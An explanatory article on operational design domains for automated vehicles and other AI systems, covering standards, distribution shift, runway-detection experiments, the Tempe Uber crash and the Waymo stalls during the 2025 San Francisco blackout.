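# AI systems at the boundary of their operational design domain: how they fail and how failures are detected and limited

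## What is an operational design domain, and what does awareness of its boundary mean?

A car is approved to drive itself only on motorways. An accident closes the lanes ahead, and the police direct all traffic down a slip road onto a minor road. If the car's software does not detect that the minor road is outside its approved conditions, the car keeps driving itself where nobody has shown that it can do so safely.

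Engineers call those approved conditions, which the car's makers specifically designed it to function in, its operational design domain (ODD). The boundary is the set of limits, on single conditions or combinations of them, where the domain ends. An excursion is a period in which a system acts autonomously outside the domain. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) use a motorway car much like this one to explain why a system has to recognise its boundary. They write for safety engineers of all kinds, with examples from farm robots, ships, drones and satellites. Their general term for the ODD is "operational domain model".

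### Where the term comes from

The term "operational design domain" is used primarily in automated driving. The usual definition comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, first issued the document in January 2014 and revised it in April 2021 with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). That revision added terms for remote support and clarified the difference between two of the levels of automation, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). No later revision was found, and SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025) refers readers only to the "current version".

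Under J3016, an ODD consists of the operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". The conditions may concern weather, geography or time of day, and may require certain kinds of traffic or road to be present or absent. One of J3016's examples is a lorry that carries parts from a particular sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Its ODD is daytime operation inside that port and on the specific roads of that route.

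Each operational design domain applies to a particular feature, so a car with a parking feature and a motorway feature has a domain for each.

A brief lapse in a listed condition may not count as an exit from the ODD. SAE International's J3016 describes a motorway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the paint is faded for a short stretch, the feature keeps driving by using other information, such as a digital map or the path of the vehicle in front. When the lines disappear for longer, it asks the human to take over. The boundary therefore depends on how long the lines are missing, which the phrase "clearly visible lane lines" does not specify. Under J3016, the automated system determines when the lapse has lasted long enough to count as an exit.

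### What an ODD lists

J3016 gives examples of conditions but no full inventory. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the standard numbered ISO 34503, provides one, sorted into three groups.

Scenery covers everything that stays in place: zones, junctions, fixed and temporary structures, and the drivable area with its type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface. A traffic light that changes colour and a bridge that opens still count as scenery. Environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light and connectivity (the vehicle's information links). Dynamic elements are things that move. ISO divides them into traffic agents (anyone using the road, including the pavement) and the subject vehicle.

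For the motorway car, road type would be classed under scenery, a rainfall limit under environment, and the absence of cyclists under dynamic elements. The diversion changes the road type and may well bring cyclists, but the weather stays the same.

*Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a HORIBA MIRA report commissioned by the British Department for Transport, criticises this grouping as it appeared in an earlier British specification with the same three headings. The report questions classing connectivity with rain, since people can design and control a data link. It also objects to grouping temporary road layouts with permanent ones, because temporary layouts keep changing throughout a deployment and testers have to vary them accordingly. It cites an alternative scheme from the PEGASUS project that has six layers, one of them for digital information alone. Both objections also apply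 to ISO 34503, which keeps both arrangements. The second matters in the motorway case, where the trouble starts with a lane closure, a temporary layout that the taxonomy groups with permanent features.

The ISO standard also excludes requirements for monitoring the attributes. It gives developers a common vocabulary for the boundary, but it does not establish whether a moving car can measure each item or specify a formal language in which a computer could check the list.

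### Design, deployment and the road today

An ODD is the conditions a system is designed to operate in. Its operational domain is the conditions it actually meets, whether or not it was designed for them. Fraunhofer's *Operational Design Domain* also uses the term this way. ISO uses it more loosely for any set of operating conditions, and calls the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment the "current" operational domain. The target operating domain is the conditions an operator expects in a particular deployment.

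HORIBA MIRA uses roundabouts to illustrate the difference between an ODD and a target operating domain. Suppose a vehicle's ODD includes roundabouts with a radius between 4 and 25 metres, and the planned route has only roundabouts between 4 and 15 metres. The target operating domain then fits within the ODD. If a survey of the route finds a roundabout of 3.8 metres, the target operating domain extends beyond the ODD, and the route or the vehicle has to change. HORIBA MIRA also wants every target operating domain to name real streets. Under this scheme, a developer who had tested only in Greenwich and Coventry could not get approval for a route in Milton Keynes.

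ISO describes the target domain as often larger than the ODD, but within a few paragraphs it also describes the ODD as generally larger than the target domain. A safe deployment needs the ODD to be larger. In practice, the target domain is probably larger more often, since ISO also concedes that no practical ODD definition will cover everything that can occur where the vehicle operates.

The diverted car shows how each domain can change while the other two stay fixed. On the day of the accident, only the operational domain changes, because the car is now on a minor road but its makers' design and its operator's plan are the same as before.

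The operator might then check how often accidents close this stretch, decide that diversions are a normal part of the service, and add the minor road to the plan. This changes only the target operating domain, and it can happen while every car in the fleet is on an open motorway. The roads are no more dangerous than before, but the mismatch between plan and design is now documented before another car encounters it. If the makers later test the car on minor roads and win approval for them, the next diversion would put the car on the same minor road, under the same plan, but inside its ODD.

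### Who has to notice

Responsibility for noticing the boundary depends on how much of the driving the system does. SAE International defines six levels of automation by how two jobs are divided between the person and the system. The first, the dynamic driving task, is the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to it, but not choosing a destination. The second, fallback, is the response to a serious system failure or an exit from the ODD. Either a person resumes driving, or the person or the system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue.

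| Level | Name | Driving task | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Human driver | Human driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Human driver, while the system steers or controls speed | Human driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Human driver, while the system steers and controls speed | Human driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System, within its ODD | Human who stays ready to take over |
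| 4 | High driving automation | System, within its ODD | System |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System, with no ODD limits | System |

Up to Level 2, a human supervises at all times, so a driver is still watching the road if the car leaves its domain. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task and has to determine for itself when conditions require fallback.

J3016 contains a Level 3 example very close to the opening case. A feature built for congested motorways encounters emergency workers directing traffic to the exit after a serious crash. The feature issues a request to intervene and must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards. The person in the driver's seat takes over, and the car never needs to stop.

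A Level 4 system cannot count on anyone being there. It must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, which may mean halting in its lane, pulling off the carriageway or returning to a depot. J3016 allows it to operate outside its ODD for a time while it does so. (The action that gets it there is a minimal risk manoeuvre, and choosing a good one is a problem in its own right.)

A driverless vehicle can also request remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives information or advice while the system keeps control of the vehicle's motion. In one of SAE International's examples, a vehicle stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. If the assistant steered or braked, that would be remote driving, which J3016 does not count as automation.

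### Perception, comprehension, projection

People who study pilots and control-room operators divide situational awareness into three parts: perceiving the relevant conditions, understanding what they mean for the task, and projecting how they will change. By analogy, a machine at the edge of its ODD has to register the conditions with its sensors, use its software to relate them to the limits of the domain, and estimate how they will change.

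AI alignment researchers also use "situational awareness" to mean a model's knowledge that it is a model being trained or tested. Awareness of an ODD's boundary involves only the older meaning of the term.

When perception fails at a boundary, the software never receives the evidence of a change. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, gives the example of cameras that work poorly in bright sunlight at oblique angles. A low sun could easily hide a diversion sign from such a camera. The type of sensor may also be the cause. Hawkins and colleagues mention an office robot for which the terms "wall" and "door" are too crude, because some sensors, such as laser rangefinders, cannot detect a translucent door.

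Comprehension can fail even when every sensor works. The diverted car detects oncoming traffic, a narrower lane and a hedge in place of the central barrier, but its software treats these as an irregular stretch of motorway and does not connect the readings to the limit they breach. The farm robot that Hawkins and colleagues describe has the same problem. Its ODD includes rain but excludes snow, and on a cold day rain turns to sleet and then snow, with no clear point at which the robot has left its domain. Better thermometers would not help much, because the difficulty is deciding what counts as snow.

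A failure of projection is harder to detect, because the car assesses its current surroundings correctly until it leaves the motorway. It is on a motorway and inside its ODD, but the queue in front is leaving by the slip road, the lanes beyond the exit are closed, and within a minute the car will be on the minor road, outside its ODD. If the car does not predict this, the first alarm sounds when it reaches the boundary. By then it has passed the hard shoulder, where it could have stopped, and the person who is supposed to take over has had no warning.

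### Adjacent systems

Much of what determines whether the car is safe lies outside its AI component. An adjacent system is any system outside that component whose state affects safety. There are four kinds: other subsystems of the same machine, infrastructure the machine reads, services it relies on, and other agents.

The machine's own subsystems include its power supply, brakes and tyres. J3016 treats "other vehicle systems" as a separate actor from the driving automation system, though SAE International acknowledges that in practice the two may share processors or code. In one of its examples, a Level 4 vehicle loses its main electrical supply and needs a backup source even to reach a minimal risk condition. HORIBA MIRA recommends adopting aerospace's minimum equipment list, which sets out the parts that must be free of faults before a system may operate in a given mode. A failed sensor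 might then lower the car's permitted speed without taking it off the road.

Infrastructure means signs, signals, lane markings and the digital maps that record them. Hawkins reviews several proposals for what an ODD should contain and singles out one because it explicitly includes infrastructure and communications. That proposal also lists the freshness of the data describing the infrastructure. The diverted car lacks fresh data if its map dates from before the accident and still shows an open motorway.

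HORIBA MIRA's engineers regard services such as satellite positioning, the mobile network and the remote-assistance centre as a particular threat, because accidents or malicious acts can interrupt or corrupt a signal. They recommend that any vehicle using wireless data stay safe without it. An assistance centre can also be working properly but have nobody free to answer.

The other agents are drivers, cyclists, pedestrians, police officers and other automated machines. SAE International mentions an officer who announces over a loudspeaker that traffic should ignore a certain stop sign. The sign is intact and the camera reads it correctly, but the vehicle should not stop for it because of the officer's announcement.

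A written ODD covers these four kinds unevenly. In ISO 34503, road users and connectivity appear in the main taxonomy, while the vehicle's internal state is covered in an informative annex. J3016 likewise lists system failure and ODD exit as separate reasons for fallback. A car on a dry, open motorway could therefore pass a check against the written domain alone even if its power supply is about to fail.

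## Why does a model's competence not match its written domain?

A car can misread the road while inside its written domain and with all its hardware working. Its makers define the ODD by road types, weather and traffic. The software that interprets the camera image is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from adjusting many numerical weights to fit a set of example images. This process does not ensure that the network is correct on exactly the images the ODD permits.

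### Three sets of inputs

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies aircraft that land using cameras, but it distinguishes three sets of inputs that can be defined for any model. The first is the set the ODD permits. The second, the in-distribution set, contains inputs from the same statistical distribution as the training data, and all other inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD). The third, the model scope, contains the inputs on which a particular model is correct.

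Nobody can write out a model scope in full, because that would require both the right answer and the model's answer for every possible input. Developers can only sample it by testing. The scope is also specific to one model. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) notes that different models trained on the same dataset respond differently to new inputs. Retraining can therefore change the model scope while the written ODD stays the same.

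Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, map the mismatches for a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. The whole map, W, is everything the car could ever meet, and region C within it is the ODD. Region M is the part of C that the trained model covers. Patches inside M, labelled B, mark inputs that the model still gets wrong.

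A rare European traffic sign lies inside C, but the detector may not have learned it because few training images include it. In that case, the sign falls in the part of C that M doesn't cover. A Chinese sign lies outside C because the makers never designed the car to read it.

For a sign in patch B, the data are adequate and the error comes from the learning. The developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and the resulting model happens to fail on this sign. A good overall score can easily hide this failure, because a detector that always misses a sign found in one of 200 test images can still score 99.5%. Dario and colleagues give the adversarial attack as another example of an error on familiar-looking data. In such an attack, someone alters an image enough to mislead the model but too slightly for a person to notice.

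The three signs call for different remedies. More photographs should help with the rare sign but may do little for the sign in patch B, where the developers probably have to change the model or its training. Neither is needed for the Chinese sign unless the company starts selling cars in China.

A model can also be right outside its ODD. For example, a detector trained on European stop signs might well recognise Chinese ones, which are also red octagons. Hodge and colleagues have no region for this case, and Dario and colleagues deliberately leave it out of their own diagram because inputs from outside the ODD should never reach the model. That is reasonable for a safety diagram, since nobody has shown that the model is reliable on such inputs. However, a system that stops at its written boundary will sometimes stop when it could have continued correctly.

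### How inputs change between training and use

Engineers call a change between the training data and the data in use a distribution shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not. Hodge and colleagues define it in terms of an input x and its label y:

p(x) changes, while p(y|x) stays the same.

p(x) is how often each input x occurs, and p(y|x) is the probability that x has the label y. For example, a vision model may learn from daytime images and then have to work at night. The change in brightness and contrast changes p(x), but p(y|x) stays the same because an image of a pedestrian still has the label "pedestrian".

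A covariate shift can raise a model's error rate even though the model has not changed, because the overall rate is the average of the rates for each kind of input, weighted by how often that kind occurs. Suppose a hypothetical detector is wrong on 1% of daytime images and 8% of night images. If 90% of the test images are from daytime, the developers will measure an error rate of 1.7%. On a service that does half its driving at night, the same detector will be wrong 4.5% of the time. If the ODD permits driving at any hour, the service will have this higher error rate without crossing a written limit.

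Hodge and colleagues list several causes, including blurred cameras, more fog than the designers expected, and dangerous situations that were too costly to collect data on. Another is importing a car designed for American roads to Britain, which also takes the car outside its ODD. They also include a temperature module that works in Celsius when the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. This example fits the definition less well, because a reading of 30 then means a different temperature, so p(y|x) has changed too.

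A semantic shift is a change in the labels. Hodge and colleagues divide it into label shift, where p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not, and concept shift, where p(x) stays the same but p(y|x) changes. A new class of object on the roads would produce a label shift. A law that reclassified electric scooters as motor vehicles would produce a concept shift, because the same photograph would need a different label. Dario and colleagues use "semantic shift" more loosely for any fundamental change in what a scene contains, including familiar objects that interact in unusual ways.

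### A runway detector and its approach cone

Dario and colleagues also measured how far a real dataset departs from a written domain. Their detector has to find the runway in a camera image during landing. Under its ODD, the runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible, and the landing must take place in clear daylight without fog, rain or other bad weather. The aircraft must also be inside the approach cone of exactly one runway. Six ranges define the cone:

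| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach track | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll (tilt to one side) | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw (nose left or right) | −10° to 10° |

The team then checked the training images in LARD, a dataset made for runway detection during landing. Of the 12,212 images, 7,868 (64%) lay inside the cone. The images are synthetic, from Google Earth Studio, and their records contain no weather or lighting data, so the team could check only the cone. Checking the other conditions as well could only have lowered the share. Dario and colleagues take the result as a sign that it is hard to work with a single definition of the ODD.

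More than a third of the images in the dataset showed approaches that the ODD forbids, so the team discarded them. That left 6,410 images from 22 runways for training and 1,458 from another five runways for checks during development. The ODD, however, permits any runway with the right markings. The cone limits where the aircraft may be but not what the ground around the runway looks like, and the ground's appearance may affect a network trained on 22 runways just as much as the aircraft's position.

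The detector was wrong on about 20% of 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. It counted as wrong if it missed the runway, marked one where there was none, or drew a box that overlapped the true one too little. The overlap had to be at least 70% of the area the two boxes covered together, which is stricter than the usual 50%.

About a fifth of the test images lay outside the cone. The published rates imply that the detector was correct on 78% of these, compared with 80% of the images inside. The cone is a sensible limit for an aircraft, but it hardly separated the images this network handled correctly from those it did not. The experiment used one small network and a strict standard, and an image from just outside the cone may look almost the same as one from just inside. Even so, models are usually stopped at their boundary because they may perform worse beyond it, and here the drop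 of two percentage points was a less serious problem than the 20% error rate inside.

### Does the written domain describe what a network gets wrong?

Ryan and McDermid (2024), safety engineers at the University of York, argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that better data collection will not fix this mismatch. They start with how their field treats physical components. Engineers build a part to work within a temperature range, for example, and a simple sensor can detect when the temperature leaves that range. A human operator understands the environment in roughly the same way as the designers did and can act when something is wrong.

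People writing an ODD describe a road by its layout, signs and weather, but a neural network receives arrays of numbers, and its errors depend on patterns in those numbers. Errors can therefore come from things that an ODD is very unlikely to list, such as murals. Ryan and McDermid show a photograph in which YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, labelled street art on a building as a bus.

They conclude that a more detailed ODD, more tests of unusual cases and more training data will at best close a few more gaps. The effort may be out of proportion to the benefit and may give engineers false confidence. They also warn against assuming that fog or rain will be difficult for a network because it is difficult for people.

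The runway images can be used to test that warning, because Dario and colleagues also ran their detector, a small version of YOLOv5, on digitally degraded copies. The heaviest fog raised the error rate from 20% to 29%. The lightest Gaussian noise, random speckle like that from a poor sensor, raised it to 32%, and the heaviest to 82%. Fog and noise have no common scale of severity, and simulated fog differs from real fog. But the written ODD excludes fog and sets no limit on noise, even though noise seems to be the bigger problem for this network.

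### The Tempe crash

Ryan and McDermid also cite a crash on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any pedestrian crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

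The car was within its written limits. Uber allowed testing on mapped routes at up to 45 mph, on urban and rural roads but not highways, and in most weather except heavy rain and snow. It set no limit on lighting. The road that night was dry and had street lights, and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The limits did not exclude pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber trained its vehicle operators to expect such pedestrians, and operators told investigators they encountered them routinely.

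The software predicted where an object would go from a typical goal for that class of object and a record of where the object had been. It assumed, for example, that a vehicle would follow its lane. It assigned no goal to an object classed as "other" and treated it as stationary. It also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crossing, but it could still have predicted her path across the road from her measured speed if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian. It never did, and each time her classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier positions.

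| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
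| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The sensors detected her for more than five seconds, but the path predictor treated her as a series of new objects, each either standing still or travelling along a lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

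By then only hard braking could have prevented the collision. Uber, worried about false alarms, had designed the system to delay such braking for one second without alerting the operator. After that second, the car could no longer avoid a crash within Uber's braking limit, and in that case the system was designed only to slow the car gradually and sound an alert. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, with the car travelling at 39 mph.

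The operator was looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her resulting failure to monitor the road, not the software, as the probable cause. It found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

The crash only partly supports Ryan and McDermid. The unstable classification is the kind of gap they describe, because nobody would have expected from the written limits that the software would class a person with a bicycle as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. But people decided that the software should discard an object's history and give pedestrians no goal of crossing mid-block. An engineer could have found both weaknesses by asking what the software would do in an ordinary event inside the written domain. Uber later changed both rules. In the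 company's simulation, the revised software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time, but a simulation of a known crash is weak evidence for how the software would handle a different one.

Volvo had also built the car with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists and might have helped. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to choose between competing commands.

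Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors. The pedestrian function was also specified only for speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling slightly faster than that for most of the approach. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a standard car of the same model. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

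A separately built detector has its own model scope, so its gaps may differ from those of the main system. The NTSB concluded that Uber removed a layer of redundancy when it switched off Volvo's system without fully replacing it. Uber later moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority, so that both systems could run together.

### Probing a model for its actual domain

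Ryan and McDermid propose to keep the human-written domain as the starting point for design, then examine the trained model to find the domain in which it actually works. Safety engineers would compare the two and decide what to do about each gap. They would retrain the model only if a gap was dangerous and nothing else in the system could deal with it more effectively. The car would then monitor the domain found by this examination. Ryan and McDermid say they are "unsure how feasible such an approach would be", and that a substantial obstacle is translating the model's internal representation into terms that a safety analysis can use.

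Work on vision models shows why the translation is hard. Some methods group test images by the model's own internal features and look for groups with many errors. This is close to the interrogation that Ryan and McDermid have in mind, but images that are similar to the network may share no property that is obvious to a person. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) object that developers then cannot tell what new data to collect (*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*).

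One method for finding where a model fails starts from the written domain. Experts list the dimensions that matter, such as how much of a pedestrian is hidden or the colour of their clothing. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, tags every test image along those dimensions. A search then looks for combinations of tags where the error rate is well above the test set's average. The result is a readable rule, such as that the detector does badly on men who are more than 90% hidden.

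The tags are sometimes wrong, which can conceal a weakness. Suppose (again with invented figures) that 80% of the images tagged "mostly hidden" really are, and that 90% of the untagged images really are not. The detector is wrong on 30% of the tagged images and 12% of the untagged ones. If e is the true error rate for hidden pedestrians and f the rate for all others, then

0.8e + 0.2f = 0.30 and 0.1e + 0.9f = 0.12,

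which gives an e of about 35%. The tagging errors had made the weakness look smaller than it was. This simple correction holds only if the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the tagger's, and Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this is not always true. CLIP does worse on street scenes where people are poorly lit or partly hidden, and those are conditions in which a pedestrian detector may well struggle too.

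*AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) generates new test cases instead of sorting old ones. A large language model picks one keyword from each of several categories, and a converter turns the keywords into an image, on which the model under test passes or fails. Each result updates a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the chance of failure at untried points and the uncertainty of that estimate. On a set fraction of the steps, the Gaussian process overrides the language model's choice of the next test. At the end, the language model summarises the failures.

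Martin and colleagues first tried this on the ten handwritten digits in ten colours, which gives 100 combinations. They trained classifiers on data that lacked the digit 7, the colour cyan or ten random combinations, so they knew where the gaps were. The search did much better when a whole digit or colour was missing than when random combinations were. It depends on failures that form a pattern, and an isolated failure such as the street-art bus may not be part of one.

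They then searched for failures in AirTrack, a system that detects other aircraft from camera images, across 1,440 possible combinations of time of day, cloud, background, season and weather. The search found failures faster when the Gaussian process chose some of the tests than when those tests were random. Nobody had planted these failures, so there was no known set of gaps to compare them with. The test images came from an image generator, and Gannamaneni and colleagues caution that generated images can introduce biases. The artificial images, rather than the weather they depict, may have caused some of the failures.

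In both methods, people choose the dimensions of the search. If nobody includes sensor noise as a category, neither method will reveal that a model fails on noisy images. Martin and colleagues hope to remove this dependence with an open vocabulary, but for now both methods find weaknesses only within the categories people chose, which is less than Ryan and McDermid asked for. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) instead derives the limits from recorded data.

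Even if interrogating a model succeeded, people would still need limits they can read. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) makes a comparison with aviation, where an authority certifies a particular aircraft design against stated airworthiness requirements. Without a stated domain, the people who deploy a system cannot tell under which conditions it stops working as intended. Responsibility also depends on readable limits. In Tempe, the software prevented operators from engaging the system off the mapped route, but the operators had to keep to the weather limits. People could not follow a limit defined as a region of a network's internal features the way they can follow a rule against driving in heavy rain.

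The actual domain would also need regular updating, because developers often retrain their models. Ryan and McDermid accept that if an update substantially changes where the model works, the safety measures built around the old gaps will also have to change, possibly including the vehicle's design. They therefore want each update to change the model's actual domain as little as possible.

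## How do adjacent systems cause failures at the boundary?

A car whose model is correct throughout its written domain can still get stuck in a junction if a system it depends on has failed or is overloaded. In Tempe, Uber had switched off the Volvo's automatic braking. In San Francisco on 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic signals and overloaded the remote-assistance service that Waymo's driverless taxis used when they were unsure about a dark signal.

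### The San Francisco power failure

The outage began with a fire at a substation owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the local utility. According to PG&E figures reported by Smart Cities Dive, the outage became significant at 1:09 pm, peaked two hours later and affected about 130,000 customers.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it should proceed, and it waits until someone answers. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the outage, that it had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. The checks had worked during smaller outages.

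Most of the detailed evidence comes from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state agencies that issue permits to robotaxi companies. Waymo (2026) filed its account on 30 January. The city's account is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed two weeks later and written with the fire, police and emergency departments. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) includes text messages from Mayor Daniel Lurie to Waymo's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, which add a few more details of timing.

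| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | First dark signals | Waymo |
| 1:09 pm | Significant outage begins | Smart Cities Dive |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual volume | Waymo |
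| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Mawakana that a car is blocking a fire engine | Mass Transit |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about robotaxis | SFMTA |
| 8:24 pm | Mawakana texts that all the cars have pulled over or are returning to base | Mass Transit |

According to Waymo, the cars had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. When requests surged at about 5 pm, replies slowed, and some cars waited at dark junctions until they received one. This added to the congestion, which was already bad enough for the city to advise people to stay at home. Waymo resumed service the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

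*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) includes an account from a passenger, an engineer named Michele Riva. His car drove normally through quieter streets, then stopped a minute from his destination at a busy junction where the signals were out and many people were crossing. He spent about three minutes trying to reach customer support, then gave up and walked home.

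The role of the mobile network is less clear. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that the blackout had knocked out cellular networks, and experts suspected that the cars had lost contact with their remote assistants. Waymo later attributed the problem to a backlog of requests to those assistants. Many cars must still have been connected to send those requests, so a general loss of contact cannot be the main cause. Some cars may still have lost their connection, but neither Waymo nor the city has published figures that would settle this.

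### How many cars stopped, and for how long?

Waymo said in its blog post that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but not how many had stalled. The company still treated that number as confidential at a conference with the state regulator on 9 January, and Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) described its public remarks as tight-lipped. Waymo voluntarily disclosed the figures three weeks later.

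Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time driving in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. By the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed from these stops without outside help. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, about 64 times.

The figure of 1,593 is a count of stops, nearly two for each car in the area. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), in its summary of a city hearing on 2 March, instead wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. Waymo cautions in its filing that some of the stops had causes other than dark signals, such as a queue of traffic ahead, so dividing the stops by the 7,000 crossings would not give the cars' failure rate at dark signals.

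The city counted 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this an undercount because staff in an emergency put their main duties ahead of record-keeping. In seven of the incidents, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

The most serious cases involved the emergency services. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to an active fire in Chinatown, and the dispatcher who called Waymo's hotline for first responders was still on hold ten minutes later. Between roughly 3 and 8 pm, the city's emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to that hotline, totalling two hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

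Waymo's account and the city's differ in places. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand, while the city documented at least four. Waymo reported no notable trouble at dark signals in the early hours, but the car that firefighters had to move at the substation was in their way at 2:20 pm. These reports may not conflict, since nobody has published why that car stopped, but a robotaxi was obstructing an emergency response more than two hours before the surge in requests.

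Waymo has not released how long its cars blocked the road, which is what matters most to an ambulance. At the March hearing, its representatives apologised for the disruption but declined to give those times or the ratio of remote operators to cars. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reported that both state regulators said they were looking into the outage. The stall counts that have since become public come from Waymo.

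### Each car could handle one dark signal

The cars could recognise a dark signal and usually crossed the junction without help, but Waymo's description of its repairs suggests that they had no information about the wider blackout. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, so that each car has this context and makes fewer requests. Staff also now get an alert when requests about dead signals suddenly rise, which should let them act sooner.

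The company had some of this information that afternoon. Its facilities had lost power by about 3 pm, and it was recalling cars for that reason two hours before the surge. But a car at a dark junction apparently could not take account of the wider blackout or of how many other cars were waiting for an answer, so it made a request that would have been sensible on an ordinary day and waited.

The cars had not clearly left their ODD. Waymo had designed them for dark signals, so a check of each junction against that design would have found nothing wrong. They exceeded a limit that depended on the combined numbers of dark signals, cars and people available to answer the cars' requests. A written ODD can include connectivity, as ISO's taxonomy does, but a data link can work perfectly while the queue of requests at the other end keeps growing.

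Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that pictures from that night show some robotaxis blocking others. Freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's approach "treats each AV as independent rather than as part of a broader system". For example, if five Waymo cars are in line at a junction, an answer for the fifth car is useless until the other four have moved, but a centre that treats the requests separately might well answer it first.

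Smith also suspected that the company had no adequate way to sort and reassign requests when they exceeded its capacity, though he called this speculation. At the March hearing, Waymo described a new triage system for operational problems, which suggests he had identified a real weakness.

### How a backlog grows

Cars that rarely need help can still overwhelm an assistance centre. In an invented example, 400 cars each reach six dark signals an hour and ask for help at one in ten of them. They make 240 requests an hour, but the centre can answer only 120, so the backlog initially grows by 120 an hour. If it kept growing at that rate, 120 cars would be waiting after an hour, and the next car to ask would wait a full hour.

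In practice, growth would slow down, because a waiting car makes no new requests. Each moving car makes 0.6 requests an hour (six signals, one request in ten). If B cars are waiting, the backlog stops growing when the remaining cars make requests exactly as fast as the centre answers them:

0.6 × (400 − B) = 120, so B = 200.

Half the fleet would then be stopped, with each car waiting about 100 minutes for an answer, while the other half would still be crossing 1,200 dark signals an hour. Many successful crossings, like the 7,000 that Waymo reported, can therefore occur during a severe jam.

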